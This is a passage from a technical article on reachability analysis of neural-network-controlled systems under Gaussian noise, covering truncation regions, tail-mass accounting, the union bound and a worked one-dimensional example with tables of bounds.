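# Truncating Gaussian noise in reachability analysis of neural network controllers, and accounting for the excluded probability

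## Why Gaussian noise defeats set-based reachability

Reachability analysis methods check whether a dynamical system, such as an aircraft or a robot, can reach a state that its designers want it to avoid. The analyst starts with a set of possible initial states and computes every state the system could be in at each later time. If none of them is unsafe, the system is safe for the period the computation covers. The idea is decades old in control engineering. Since the late 2010s, researchers have extended it to systems in which a neural network chooses the control action, because these networks can control a system well but their behaviour is hard to predict from their weights. The methods all require bounds on whatever is uncertain, but Gaussian noise, a standard model of random disturbance, is unbounded.

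### The closed loop and its reachable sets

Let x(t) be the state of the system at time step t; for a car it might hold position and speed. A neural network π takes the state as its input and returns a control action, and a function f gives the state that the physics would produce next. Adding a random disturbance w(t), drawn afresh at every step, gives the model

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) + w(t).

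The closed loop consists of the physical system, or plant, and the network, each of which receives the other's output at every step. The reachable set at step t is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at that step. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) defines these sets recursively, with the set for step t+1 obtained by applying one step of the closed loop to every state in the set for step t.

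Computing the recursion exactly is intractable because a network can map even a simple box of states to a very complicated shape. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the true one, and in practice "reachable set" usually means this computed set. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set, and the proof holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the over-approximation may be too large.

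How much a tool overestimates the reachable set depends largely on how it treats the link between state and control. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), without noise, and the controller is the small neural network u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. This controller simplifies to u = −0.5x, so each step halves the state, and the interval [−1, 1] becomes [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool that bounds the network's output separately gets the range [−0.5, 0.5] for u, adds that whole range to every state, and returns [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, its interval is about [−58, 58], while the true interval is about [−0.001, 0.001].

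Everett and colleagues avoid this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, so that the bound on the control still varies with the state. They point out that a controller would hardly ever apply both of its extreme outputs at the same state. In the small loop, with lines of slope one half, the enclosure after one step is [−0.75, 0.75], which is wider than the true reachable set but smaller than the initial set. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which the cruder approach, bounding the controller separately from the plant, fails to show that the closed loop is stable.

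Reachable sets can also be computed on a grid. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divides the state space into cells, uses a verification tool to list the actions that the network might choose somewhere in each cell, and marks every cell to which any of those actions could lead. A toy problem, in which an underpowered car rocks its way out of a valley, took 341,523 cells. A simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system took 3.65 million cells, and bounding its networks took 175 hours of processor time. The method proved that no near mid-air collision occurs if the pilot's acceleration stays within assumed limits. Raising the limit from a third to a half of gravitational acceleration made the reachable set overlap the collision zone, so the method could no longer prove that collisions were avoided.

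Current tools use more flexible shapes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools tackled 12 benchmarks. CORA encloses the states in polynomial zonotopes, which are curved sets described by polynomials. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach follow the plant with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval attached. CORA verified a quadrotor with twelve state variables in about 33 seconds. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, its computed set grew explosively over the 40-second horizon, although the simulated runs looked stable, and the result was "unknown". None of the 12 benchmarks has Gaussian noise. The only additive disturbance among them is an error of at most 0.0001 in a model of a car.

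### What an unbounded disturbance does

Set-based reachability computations need a limit on how large the disturbance can be. Everett and colleagues allow the noise distribution to be unknown but require its range to be known and finite. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) adopts the same restriction specifically to obtain a bounded reachable set. Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that safety verification in critical systems "requires firm bounds on dynamic uncertainties".

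*Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) gives the example x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), where w(t) is Gaussian with mean zero. Suppose the state is one-dimensional and starts at 0. If the noise always lay between −b and b, the reachable set after t steps would be [−tb, tb], which grows with t but stays bounded. But a Gaussian variable has positive density at every real number, so x(1) can take any value and the reachable set is the whole line after a single step. In n dimensions, it is the whole of n-dimensional space. The same problem occurs in continuous time. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) notes that a system driven only by Brownian motion can reach the entire state space at any time after zero.

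With Gaussian noise, a set-based tool would return the same result for a well-tuned autopilot as for a network with random weights. From a given state x, the plant and the network produce a single point f(x, π(x)), and the noise then spreads the next state over the whole space around it. Any unsafe region of positive size therefore overlaps the reachable set from the first step onwards, whichever controller is used. If the noise enters only some components of the state, the set becomes unbounded in those directions first.

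That result is correct because failure is possible under Gaussian noise, though it may be extremely improbable. A normal variable lands more than ten standard deviations from its mean with probability about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, and a reachable set includes those outcomes regardless of how unlikely they are.

Gaussian noise can be a convenient model for disturbances that have physical limits, such as gusts and sensor errors. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) calls it commonplace to use Gaussians for quantities known to be bounded. But a physical limit helps only if it is known, and a worst-case analysis up to that limit can still be very pessimistic. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) make both criticisms of methods that treat random disturbances as adversarial.

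The car in the valley illustrates the second complaint. Julian and Kochenderfer could prove that it reaches its goal for disturbances up to 0.25, on a scale where full throttle is 1. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the car, it still reached the goal at any level below 0.5. Random disturbances of the same sizes had no visible effect on how long it took.

### From possibility to probability

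Under Gaussian noise, it is therefore not useful to ask whether the system can fail, so we ask how likely it is to fail within a given time. The horizon T is the number of time steps over which the designer wants safety. The failure probability is the probability that the state enters the unsafe set at any step within the horizon. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) defines the complementary quantity, the probability of staying safe throughout the horizon, and uses the worst starting state when the system may start anywhere in a set.

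The horizon has to be finite because, as Laurenti and Lahijanian remark, a system with additive Gaussian noise has zero probability of staying safe forever. If the safe set is bounded, then from any safe state the next disturbance has at least some fixed probability p > 0 of pushing the system out. The probability of staying safe for T steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^T, which tends to zero as T grows. Even over a finite horizon, the exact probability of staying safe is generally intractable, including for linear systems. One can hope to compute a sound bound instead, which is a number that is never below the true failure probability under the stated model.

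Published bounds differ in what they cover. Liu and colleagues (2024) define a probabilistic reachable set for a single step t as a set that contains the state at that step with probability above 1 − δ. With δ = 0.001, the probability that the state is outside the set for step 30 is below 0.001, and the same is true for step 31. Neither figure is a bound on the probability that the state is outside its set at at least one step.

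Suppose the state is unsafe with probability 0.001 at each of 50 steps. If the same runs are unsafe at every step, the failure probability over the whole trajectory is also 0.001. If the steps are independent, it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.049. If no run is unsafe twice, it is 0.05. This is the maximum, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound).

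Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, distinguish stage-wise constraints, which limit the probability of being unsafe at each step, from joint constraints, which limit it over the entire trajectory. Stage-wise constraints are popular for controllers that run indefinitely, for which the joint probability of safety is zero under mild assumptions. For a finite horizon, they consider joint constraints generally more meaningful. Under a stage-wise constraint, an aircraft that enters the ground at step 10 and, in the model, comes out again at step 12 counts as safe at step 12. To keep track of earlier violations, Schmid and colleagues add a binary variable to the state, which starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 once the trajectory leaves the safe set.

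*Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) contains the same warning about constraints that hold only at each time separately. In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025), Liu, Jafarpour and Chen acknowledge that their earlier bounds certify safety at only one step, and instead require the state to be safe at all steps up to T with probability at least 1 − δ. Here, "failure probability" refers to the whole trajectory unless qualified.

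Methods for bounding the probability of failure fall into two families. The first restricts the noise to a bounded set that holds most of its probability (the truncation region), analyses the system as if the noise stayed there, and adds the excluded probability (the tail mass) to the failure bound. This approach is practical because it can reuse existing set-based tools. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) applies the core idea to a single network with a random input. If a region holds the input with probability p, and the network maps the whole region into the safe set, then the output is safe with probability at least p. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) applies truncation to a closed-loop system, cutting a normal distribution at a chosen width before an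 ordinary reachability computation. The second family keeps the full distribution in the analysis. Some of its methods look for a certificate, a function of the state whose expected change per step is bounded. Others replace the system with a finite probabilistic model, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does with a Markov decision process. More recently, Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*, derive probabilistic reachable sets for linear systems with unbounded noise from bounds on how fast the tails fall.

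### The running example

To compare such methods it helps to have one system on which all of them can run. The running example puts noise into the small loop from above:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with u(t) = −0.5·ReLU(x(t)) + 0.5·ReLU(−x(t)).

Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). The disturbances w(t) are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The state starts at x(0) = 0, the horizon is T = 50, and the system fails if |x(t)| exceeds 1 at any step. A stricter variant lowers the limit to 0.6, which makes failure more likely. The noise level and the safe interval match a test case by Laurenti and Lahijanian that has no controller and a ten-step horizon.

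The controller is a neural network with only two hidden neurons, but larger networks can also match control laws exactly. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that deep ReLU networks can exactly represent any explicit model predictive control law, a piecewise-linear rule that engineers compute in advance by optimisation.

The example is useful because its true failure probability can be computed. Each x(t) is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal, and its variance has an explicit formula. Computing the failure probability over the whole trajectory takes more work, but only a one-dimensional numerical integration at each step. Neither calculation is possible for a realistic network, so a bound of 10⁻⁴ might be close to the true probability or a billion times too high. Simulation would not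 resolve this, because an event of probability 10⁻¹² will almost certainly not occur in a million runs.

Because the true value is known, a supposedly sound bound that falls below it reveals an error in the argument or the arithmetic, and the ratio of a correct bound to the true value measures how loose the bound is. The algebra also removes the network's over-approximation error, so any remaining gap comes from the treatment of the noise. However, the example has only one state variable, so it doesn't show the difficulties that high dimension adds.

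## Boxes, ellipsoids and balls that hold most of the noise

The running example has a single noise variable, so the natural truncation region is an interval around zero. At truncation level k, the interval is [−kσ, kσ], where σ = 0.1 is the standard deviation. Its tail mass is 2(1 − Φ(k)), where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below k. With k = 3.29, the interval is [−0.329, 0.329] and the tail mass is 0.001. Most vehicles have several noise components, so the analyst has to choose the region's shape as well as its size.

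Let w be the n-dimensional noise vector at one step. The truncation region is a bounded set W in ℝⁿ, which the analyst fixes before the noise occurs. An upper bound on the tail mass, P(w ∉ W), is enough for a sound result. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas define a p-level confidence region as any set that contains the random vector with probability at least p. The examples below use p = 0.999 at a single step. Over a horizon, the tail masses of the steps add up.

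### The mass of a box and of an ellipsoid

Suppose the components of w are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviations σ₁, …, σₙ. The box at level k contains every w with |wᵢ| ≤ kσᵢ for all i. Each component stays within its limits with probability 2Φ(k) − 1, and because the components are independent we can multiply, so the box has mass

(2Φ(k) − 1)ⁿ.

For the box to hold probability p, each factor must equal p^(1/n), so k = √2·erf⁻¹(p^(1/n)), where erf is the error function and erf(k/√2) = 2Φ(k) − 1. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, call k the truncation width. In two dimensions, each component must stay inside its interval with probability about 0.9995, which gives k = 3.481.

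An ellipsoid contains every w with wᵀΣ⁻¹w ≤ r², where Σ is the covariance matrix. If Σ = LLᵀ and z = L⁻¹w, the components of z are independent standard normal variables, and wᵀΣ⁻¹w equals z₁² + … + zₙ². This sum has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, so the ellipsoid has probability p when r² is the p-quantile of that distribution. In two dimensions this probability is 1 − exp(−r²/2), so p = 0.999 gives r = √(2 ln 1000) ≈ 3.717. If all components of w are independent with the same standard deviation σ, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius rσ.

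These sizes depend heavily on the noise being Gaussian. If only the mean and covariance are known, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas use Chebyshev's inequality to get an ellipsoid with r² = n/(1 − p). In two dimensions with p = 0.999, its radius is 44.7, twelve times the Gaussian radius.

### Noise that is only sub-Gaussian

The sub-Gaussian assumption is much weaker than the Gaussian one but keeps the fast-falling tails. A random vector X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if

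E[exp(λ⟨ℓ, X⟩)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

for every unit vector ℓ and every real number λ. Gaussian noise with covariance σ²I satisfies this with equality. The class also includes every bounded distribution with mean zero. For such noise Liu and colleagues (2024) use a bound on the Euclidean norm: with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖X‖ ≤ σ√(C₁n + C₂ ln(1/δ)).

The constant C₁ sets how fast the radius grows with dimension, and C₂ sets how fast it grows as the tail mass δ shrinks. Liu and colleagues note that the dependence on n and δ is the best possible, but the constants can be improved.

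The looseness came from the standard proof. It picks a finite net of directions, bounds the tail of X in each of them, and applies the union bound across the net. A net fine enough to cover the sphere has very many points, which inflates C₁. Liu, Power and Chen (2025), in *A New Proof of Sub-Gaussian Norm Concentration Inequality*, avoid the net by averaging exp(λ⟨ℓ, X⟩) over all directions ℓ. The expected value of this average is still at most exp(λ²σ²/2). They also show that the average is at least (1 − ε²)^(n/2)·exp(ε|λ|‖X‖) for any ε between 0 and 1, which turns a statement about directions into one about the norm. Markov's inequality then yields

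P(‖X‖ > r) ≤ (1 − ε²)^(−n/2) · exp(−ε²r²/(2σ²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for r gives C₁ = ln(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and C₂ = 2/ε². Liu and colleagues use these constants in their 2025 work on whole trajectories.

As ε rises from 0 to 1, C₁ grows from 1 to infinity and C₂ falls from infinity to 2. For δ = 0.001, the radius is smallest when ε is about 0.95 in two dimensions and 0.62 in a hundred. Liu, Power and Chen also give a radius without ε, σ(√n + √(2 ln(1/δ))), which is easier to use but somewhat larger.

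The new constants give a much smaller radius in high dimension. With σ = 1 and the parameters of the linear example in the 2024 paper, the old constants give a radius of 5.62 in two dimensions and 28.5 in 100 dimensions, while the new constants, with the best ε, give 4.52 and 12.7. If the noise is known to be Gaussian, the chi-square quantile gives the exact radius, which is smaller still.

A box is also easy to construct for sub-Gaussian noise. Each component exceeds kσ in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−k²/2), so by the union bound, a box with half-width kσ holds all n components with probability at least 1 − δ if k = √(2 ln(2n/δ)), even if the components are dependent. For δ = 0.001, k is 4.07 in two dimensions and 4.94 in a hundred.

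### How size depends on dimension

The table gives, in standard deviations, the sizes of the regions that hold 99.9% of standard normal noise and the radius that the sub-Gaussian bound guarantees with the best ε. The values are rounded to the nearest thousandth; for a proof, they should be rounded up instead.

| Dimension n | Gaussian ball, radius | Gaussian box, half-width | Sub-Gaussian ball, radius |
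|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.717 | 3.481 | 4.524 |
| 6 | 4.739 | 3.765 | 5.416 |
| 12 | 5.737 | 3.934 | 6.354 |
| 100 | 12.225 | 4.417 | 12.734 |

The ball's radius has to grow roughly as √n because most noise vectors lie about that far from the origin when n is large. Each zᵢ² has mean 1, so the squared distance from the origin has mean n. Its standard deviation is √(2n), which is small compared with n when n is large. In a hundred dimensions, more than 99% of noise vectors lie between 8 and 12 from the origin. A ball of radius 5 holds less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the probability, even though the density is highest at the origin, because the ball has so little volume compared with the region farther out.

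The box grows far more slowly than the ball as the dimension n increases. Each component may leave its interval with probability of about 0.001/n, and a Gaussian tail falls roughly as exp(−k²/2), so k only has to grow about as fast as √(2 ln n). Going from two dimensions to a hundred raises the half-width of the box by 27% but more than triples the radius of the ball.

The share of the noise that a "three-sigma" region holds depends on the region's shape and dimension. A box at level 3 holds 99.7% of the noise in one dimension, 98.4% in six and 76% in a hundred. An ellipsoid at level 3 holds 83% in six dimensions and 30% in twelve.

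For standard normal noise, the ball has the smallest volume of any set with the same mass, because it consists of the points where the density is highest. The box's corners lie at distance k√n from the origin, which is 4.92 in two dimensions and 44.2 in a hundred. In two dimensions the box has area 48.5 and the disc 43.4. The box has about three times the volume of the ball in six dimensions and about 3 × 10²⁵ times in a hundred.

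For safety, a region's volume often matters less than how far it extends towards the unsafe set. Suppose a weighted sum a·w of the noise components pushes the state towards that set. The largest value of a·w is k‖a‖₁ over the box and r‖a‖₂ over the ball, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖a‖₂ is the Euclidean length of a. In a hundred dimensions, if one component has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the maximum is 4.42 over the box and 12.2 over the ball. If every component has weight 0.1, the maximum is 44.2 over the box and still 12.2 over the ball.

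### Matching the shape to the tool

The choice of shape often depends on the verification tool. Interval methods work with boxes throughout, and adding a noise box to a box of states only widens each side by kσᵢ. For example, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) assumes a box of states at each step, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) starts from a box around the estimated state.

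Linear bound propagation, which encloses a network between two linear functions of its input, also suits boxes but can accept other shapes. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) gives a closed formula for the extremes of those linear functions over a family of norm balls that includes the box and the Euclidean ball. For these two shapes, the formula reduces to the k‖a‖₁ and r‖a‖₂ above. A tool can therefore bound the network over a Euclidean ball without first converting the ball to a box. If the tool then stores the reachable set as a box, it loses the round shape after one step.

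Ellipsoids suit semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. These methods describe sets by quadratic inequalities, and an ellipsoid needs only one. In *Reach-SDP*, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) use ellipsoids and polytopes for a linear plant with a neural network controller, and note that boxes would work too. They found that polytopes can be very tight if their faces point in the right directions, but that finding those directions becomes prohibitively hard in higher dimensions, where ellipsoids scale better. A drawback of ellipsoids is that the sum of two is usually not an ellipsoid, so when noise enters at every step, the tool has to enclose each sum in a new one.

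Converting between the shapes adds volume. The smallest box around a ball has 1.27 times the ball's volume in two dimensions, 12 times in six and about 3,070 times in twelve. The smallest ball around a box has 1.57 times the box's volume in two dimensions and 17 times in six.

Converting a set to another shape also changes the mass it holds. In six dimensions, the smallest box around the 99.9% ball has a tail mass of only 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who still counts 0.001 as excluded works with a larger set and overstates its tail mass. If the tool needs a box, it is better to compute a 99.9% box directly, which has half-width 3.765 instead of 4.739.

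Fisac and colleagues use the box formula above in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, but a footnote wrongly describes the result as, in effect, the smallest box containing the confidence ellipsoid. The box and the ellipsoid have equal mass, and neither contains the other. In two dimensions with p = 0.999, the box has half-width 3.481 and the disc has radius 3.717, so the disc extends past all four sides of the box. Their probability claim still holds because they calculate the mass of the box directly.

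### Correlated, partial and state-dependent noise

The product formula for the box assumes independent components. When components are correlated, the usual remedy is to whiten the noise by computing z = L⁻¹w as above, cut z to a box, and map that box back with L. For example, suppose two components each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.99, as might happen when one gust pushes on both. The result is a thin parallelogram with area 6.8 and mass exactly 0.999, while a box that ignores the correlation has area 48.5. Modares and colleagues' method cuts independent standard normal variables to a box and maps it to a zonotope, which is the image of a box under a linear map.

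Ignoring the correlation makes the region larger than necessary, but it remains sound. An inequality of Šidák implies that a Gaussian vector with mean zero lies in a box centred at the origin with at least the product of the component probabilities, whatever the correlations, so (2Φ(k) − 1)ⁿ remains a valid lower bound on the mass. Szarek and Werner take this inequality as a starting point in *Confidence Regions for Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*. The Gaussian correlation inequality extends Šidák's inequality to any convex sets that are symmetric about the origin. *Royen's Proof of the Gaussian Correlation Inequality* (Latała and Matlak, 2015) presents its proof.

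Some tools accept only boxes aligned with the axes. If L is the lower-triangular Cholesky factor of Σ, the smallest such box around the parallelogram has half-widths 3.48 and 3.94, whereas the box that ignored the correlation had half-width 3.48 in both directions. Whitening therefore helps only if the tool accepts the parallelogram itself.

The ellipsoid formula fails when noise acts in only some directions, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse. For example, a random force on a car might change its position and speed together, so that w = Bv for a fixed vector B and a single normal variable v. The noise w then has two components but only one source. Modares and colleagues treat such noise as a degenerate Gaussian, whose values all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

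The solution is to truncate the source v instead. With probability 0.999, |v| is at most 3.291 standard deviations, and w then lies on a line segment. The n in the mass formulas should count independent noise sources. A drone with twelve state variables and independent noise on its three velocities needs a ball of radius 4.03 in those three directions, rather than 5.74 in all twelve. Some tools cannot take such a flat region. The semidefinite program of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which does not exist here, so the analyst would have to thicken the region slightly into a full ellipsoid.

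The covariance may also depend on the state, for example if turbulence increases with speed. We can then write w = G(x)v, where v is standard normal noise independent of the current state x. Truncating v to a fixed region gives the same tail mass at every state, and the region for w stretches or shrinks with G(x).

A tool that uses one fixed region for w has to size it for the noisiest state. Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly assume, for continuous-time systems, that a single σ² bounds G(x)G(x)ᵀ in every direction and at every state. Suppose the standard deviation in the running example rose from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0.2 at the edge of the safe interval. The fixed region would then be [−0.658, 0.658]. Its tail mass would be 0.001 at the edge but about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ at the centre, where an interval half as wide would give a tail mass of 0.001. If G(x) were unbounded over the states analysed, no fixed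 region would work.

There may be no formula for the distribution of a neural perception system's errors. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) replaces the perception component with noise, obtains high-confidence bounds on that noise from recorded trajectories, and uses those bounds in a reachability analysis.

### Known noise and unknown parameters

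In statistics, a confidence region is usually for a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the means of normal distributions in Šidák's 1967 paper. The geometry is the same as for a truncation region, but the event is different, and confusing the two can make an analysis unsound.

Suppose an engineer measures 100 independent gusts with a known standard deviation of 0.1. The 99.9% confidence interval for the mean gust extends 0.033 either side of the sample average. If the true mean is zero, the next gust has a 99.9% probability of falling within 0.329 of zero, but only a 26% probability of falling within 0.033. More measurements would narrow the confidence interval towards a point without changing the spread of the gusts.

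Noise is drawn afresh at each step, so it may fall outside its region at one step and inside it at the next, whereas a fixed parameter that lies outside its interval does so at every step. Fisac and colleagues' region is like the parameter's interval, because their disturbance is an unknown but fixed function of the state, and the Gaussian distribution describes their belief about its value. If the region excludes the true value at some state, it does so every time the system returns there.

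Modares and colleagues handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Disturbances that acted while the data were recorded are fixed but unknown, and narrowing them down shrinks the set of models consistent with the data. Future disturbances are still random and enter the reachable set at every step. An analyst who estimates the noise covariance from data faces both kinds of uncertainty.

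## The union-bound argument, premise by premise

The union bound sums the tail masses of the individual steps to bound the failure probability over the whole horizon. The proof takes only a few lines, but its premises and the interpretation of its result need more care.

### The theorem and its proof

Let W(t) be the truncation region for the disturbance w(t), for t = 0, …, T − 1. An excursion is a step at which w(t) falls outside W(t). The analyst picks a set R(0) that contains the initial state, and a tool then computes sets R(1), …, R(T) such that

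f(x, π(x)) + w ∈ R(t+1) for every x ∈ R(t) and every w ∈ W(t).

Suppose that the probability of an excursion at step t is at most δ(t), and that none of the sets R(0), …, R(T) contains an unsafe state. Then

P(failure within the horizon) ≤ δ(0) + δ(1) + … + δ(T − 1).

To prove this, consider a run without excursions. Its initial state lies in R(0). Whenever x(t) lies in R(t), the disturbance w(t) lies in W(t), so x(t+1) lies in R(t+1). By induction, the state stays inside the computed sets at every step, so the run is safe. Every run that fails therefore contains at least one excursion, and by the union bound the probability of this is at most the sum of the δ(t).

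The proof uses the original Gaussian noise. Truncation only determines which disturbances the reachability computation must include, and the sum of the δ(t) bounds the probability that any disturbance is excluded. With T = 1, the argument reduces to the lemma for a single network in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*.

Liu and colleagues give the multi-step version in their 2024 paper, as a baseline for their own method. They allow a tail mass of δ/t at each of the first t steps and use the sub-Gaussian radius for the truncation region. This bounds the distance between the noisy and noise-free states at step t, with probability at least 1 − δ. They state the result only for step t, but a run without excursions also stays within the corresponding distance at every earlier step, so the argument covers the whole trajectory with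 the same probability.

### The running example

In the running example, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), and truncation at level k confines w(t) to [−0.1k, 0.1k]. If |x(t)| is at most r, then |x(t+1)| is at most 0.5r + 0.1k. With x(0) = 0, this gives |x(t)| ≤ 0.2k(1 − 0.5ᵗ), which is below 0.2k at every step.

| Truncation level k | Bound on the size of the state | Tail mass at one step | Sum over 50 steps |
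|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

With k = 5, the state stays within [−1, 1] unless there is an excursion, so the failure probability is at most about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Proving the stricter limit of 0.6 requires lowering k to 3, which raises the bound to 0.135. With k = 6, the tail mass is far smaller, but the computed set reaches 1.2, so neither limit can be proved.

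### The noise law and the history

The δ(t) come from an assumed distribution. If the true standard deviation in the running example were 0.12 instead of 0.1, the region [−0.5, 0.5] would extend only 4.17 standard deviations on each side of zero. The tail masses would then sum to 0.0015, 54 times the reported bound.

However, the distribution need not be exactly right. The proof uses only an upper bound on the tail mass, so the noise can have any shape inside the region. For Gaussian noise with mean zero, overestimating the covariance makes the bound looser but keeps it sound. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) assume that, wherever their learned dynamics model is reliable, its average prediction is correct and its noise covariance is never smaller than the true one.

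The bound δ(t) must also hold for the noise that the closed loop meets at step t, which may depend on what happened earlier. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation rises from 0.1 at the centre of the safe interval to 0.2 at its edge, the region [−0.329, 0.329] has a tail mass of 0.001 at the centre but about 0.1 at the edge. Earlier disturbances determine where the state is, so the analyst should check that the tail mass is at most δ(t) at every state in R(t). The theorem applies if the bound holds after every possible history in which no excursion has occurred.

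When the region comes from data, a bound that is correct at each state separately may not be enough. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* gives a disturbance bound that is correct with probability p at any single state, which is weaker than being correct with probability p at all states along a trajectory simultaneously.

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the order of the words in a guarantee matters. Because the noise distribution is unknown, the paper uses recorded disturbances to construct a function whose positive values mark a region of safe states. One theorem first fixes a state in that region, then states that, with high confidence over the recordings, the system remains in the region for one more step with probability at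 least 1 − ε.

Wu and colleagues point out that this does not directly extend to several steps of a random trajectory. An unlucky set of recordings could give wrong answers at only some states, and the trajectory may visit those states. For functions that are linear in their parameters, Wu and colleagues prove that, with high confidence, the one-step bound holds at all states in the region at once. It follows that the system stays in the region for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T.

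### The set computation

Each set R(t) must contain every successor of every state in the previous set, for every disturbance in the truncation region. A set drawn around simulated trajectories does not meet this condition, because the simulations may have missed the worst combination of disturbances.

Approximating the dynamics can also break the condition. Frauenknecht and colleagues enclose the states in ellipsoids and move each ellipsoid forward with a linear approximation of the dynamics. They note that this alone systematically underestimates the spread, so they enlarge the ellipsoid at each step by a bound on the linearisation error. They calculate this bound from limits on how quickly the gradient of the dynamics and the noise level can change.

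An overestimate is sound but may force the analyst to accept a much larger tail mass. Suppose a tool encloses each ReLU in the running example between two lines of slope one half. At each step, it then multiplies its bound on the state by 0.75 instead of 0.5 before adding the noise. With noise cut at level k, the computed set approaches [−0.4k, 0.4k]. Proving that the state stays within the limit of 1 therefore requires k = 2.5, and the bound on the failure probability becomes 0.62 instead of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

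The noise and the controller are the same in both calculations, so the entire difference comes from the enclosure of a two-neuron network. Improvements in ordinary reachability tools therefore help here too. For example, Everett and colleagues report that combining linear programming with splitting the input set reduced the overestimate tenfold, in half the computation time of the best earlier method.

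### Counting every random source

The theorem above has one random disturbance per step. If the initial state is also random, the analyst must choose a region for it and add the probability outside that region to the sum. Suppose x(0) in the running example is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Truncating it at five standard deviations gives |x(0)| ≤ 0.5, and the later states remain below 1. The sum then has 51 terms instead of 50, which hardly changes the bound.

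Sensor noise can make a much bigger difference. Suppose the controller receives x(t) + v(t), where the sensor error v(t) is independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.5v(t) + w(t).

If we cut v(t) and w(t) at the same level k, the state stays below 0.3k, so k can be at most 3.33 under the limit of 1. There are now 100 random variables to cut, and the bound rises to 0.086. Treating −0.5v(t) + w(t) as one normal variable with standard deviation 0.112 gives k = 4.47 and lowers the bound to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. This works because the small network is exactly linear. With a real network, the sensor error passes through a nonlinear function, so the analyst generally has to cut it separately.

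The same applies to a controller that randomises its actions or a communication link that drops messages at random. Errors with a known limit add no tail mass, but the set computation must include them. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) do this for a neural network that imitates a slower controller. They bound the difference between the two controllers' actions, convert that bound into one on the resulting change in the state, and add a bound on the random noise. Their noise term can cover external disturbances, measurement noise and mismatch between model and plant.

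### Dependence between steps

The union bound does not require independence. If excursions tend to happen in the same runs, the sum is pessimistic but still sound. The set computation is also valid under dependence, because it covers every sequence of disturbances inside the regions.

If the disturbances are independent and each has tail mass δ, the probability that none leaves its region is (1 − δ)^T. The failure probability is then at most

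1 − (1 − δ)^T.

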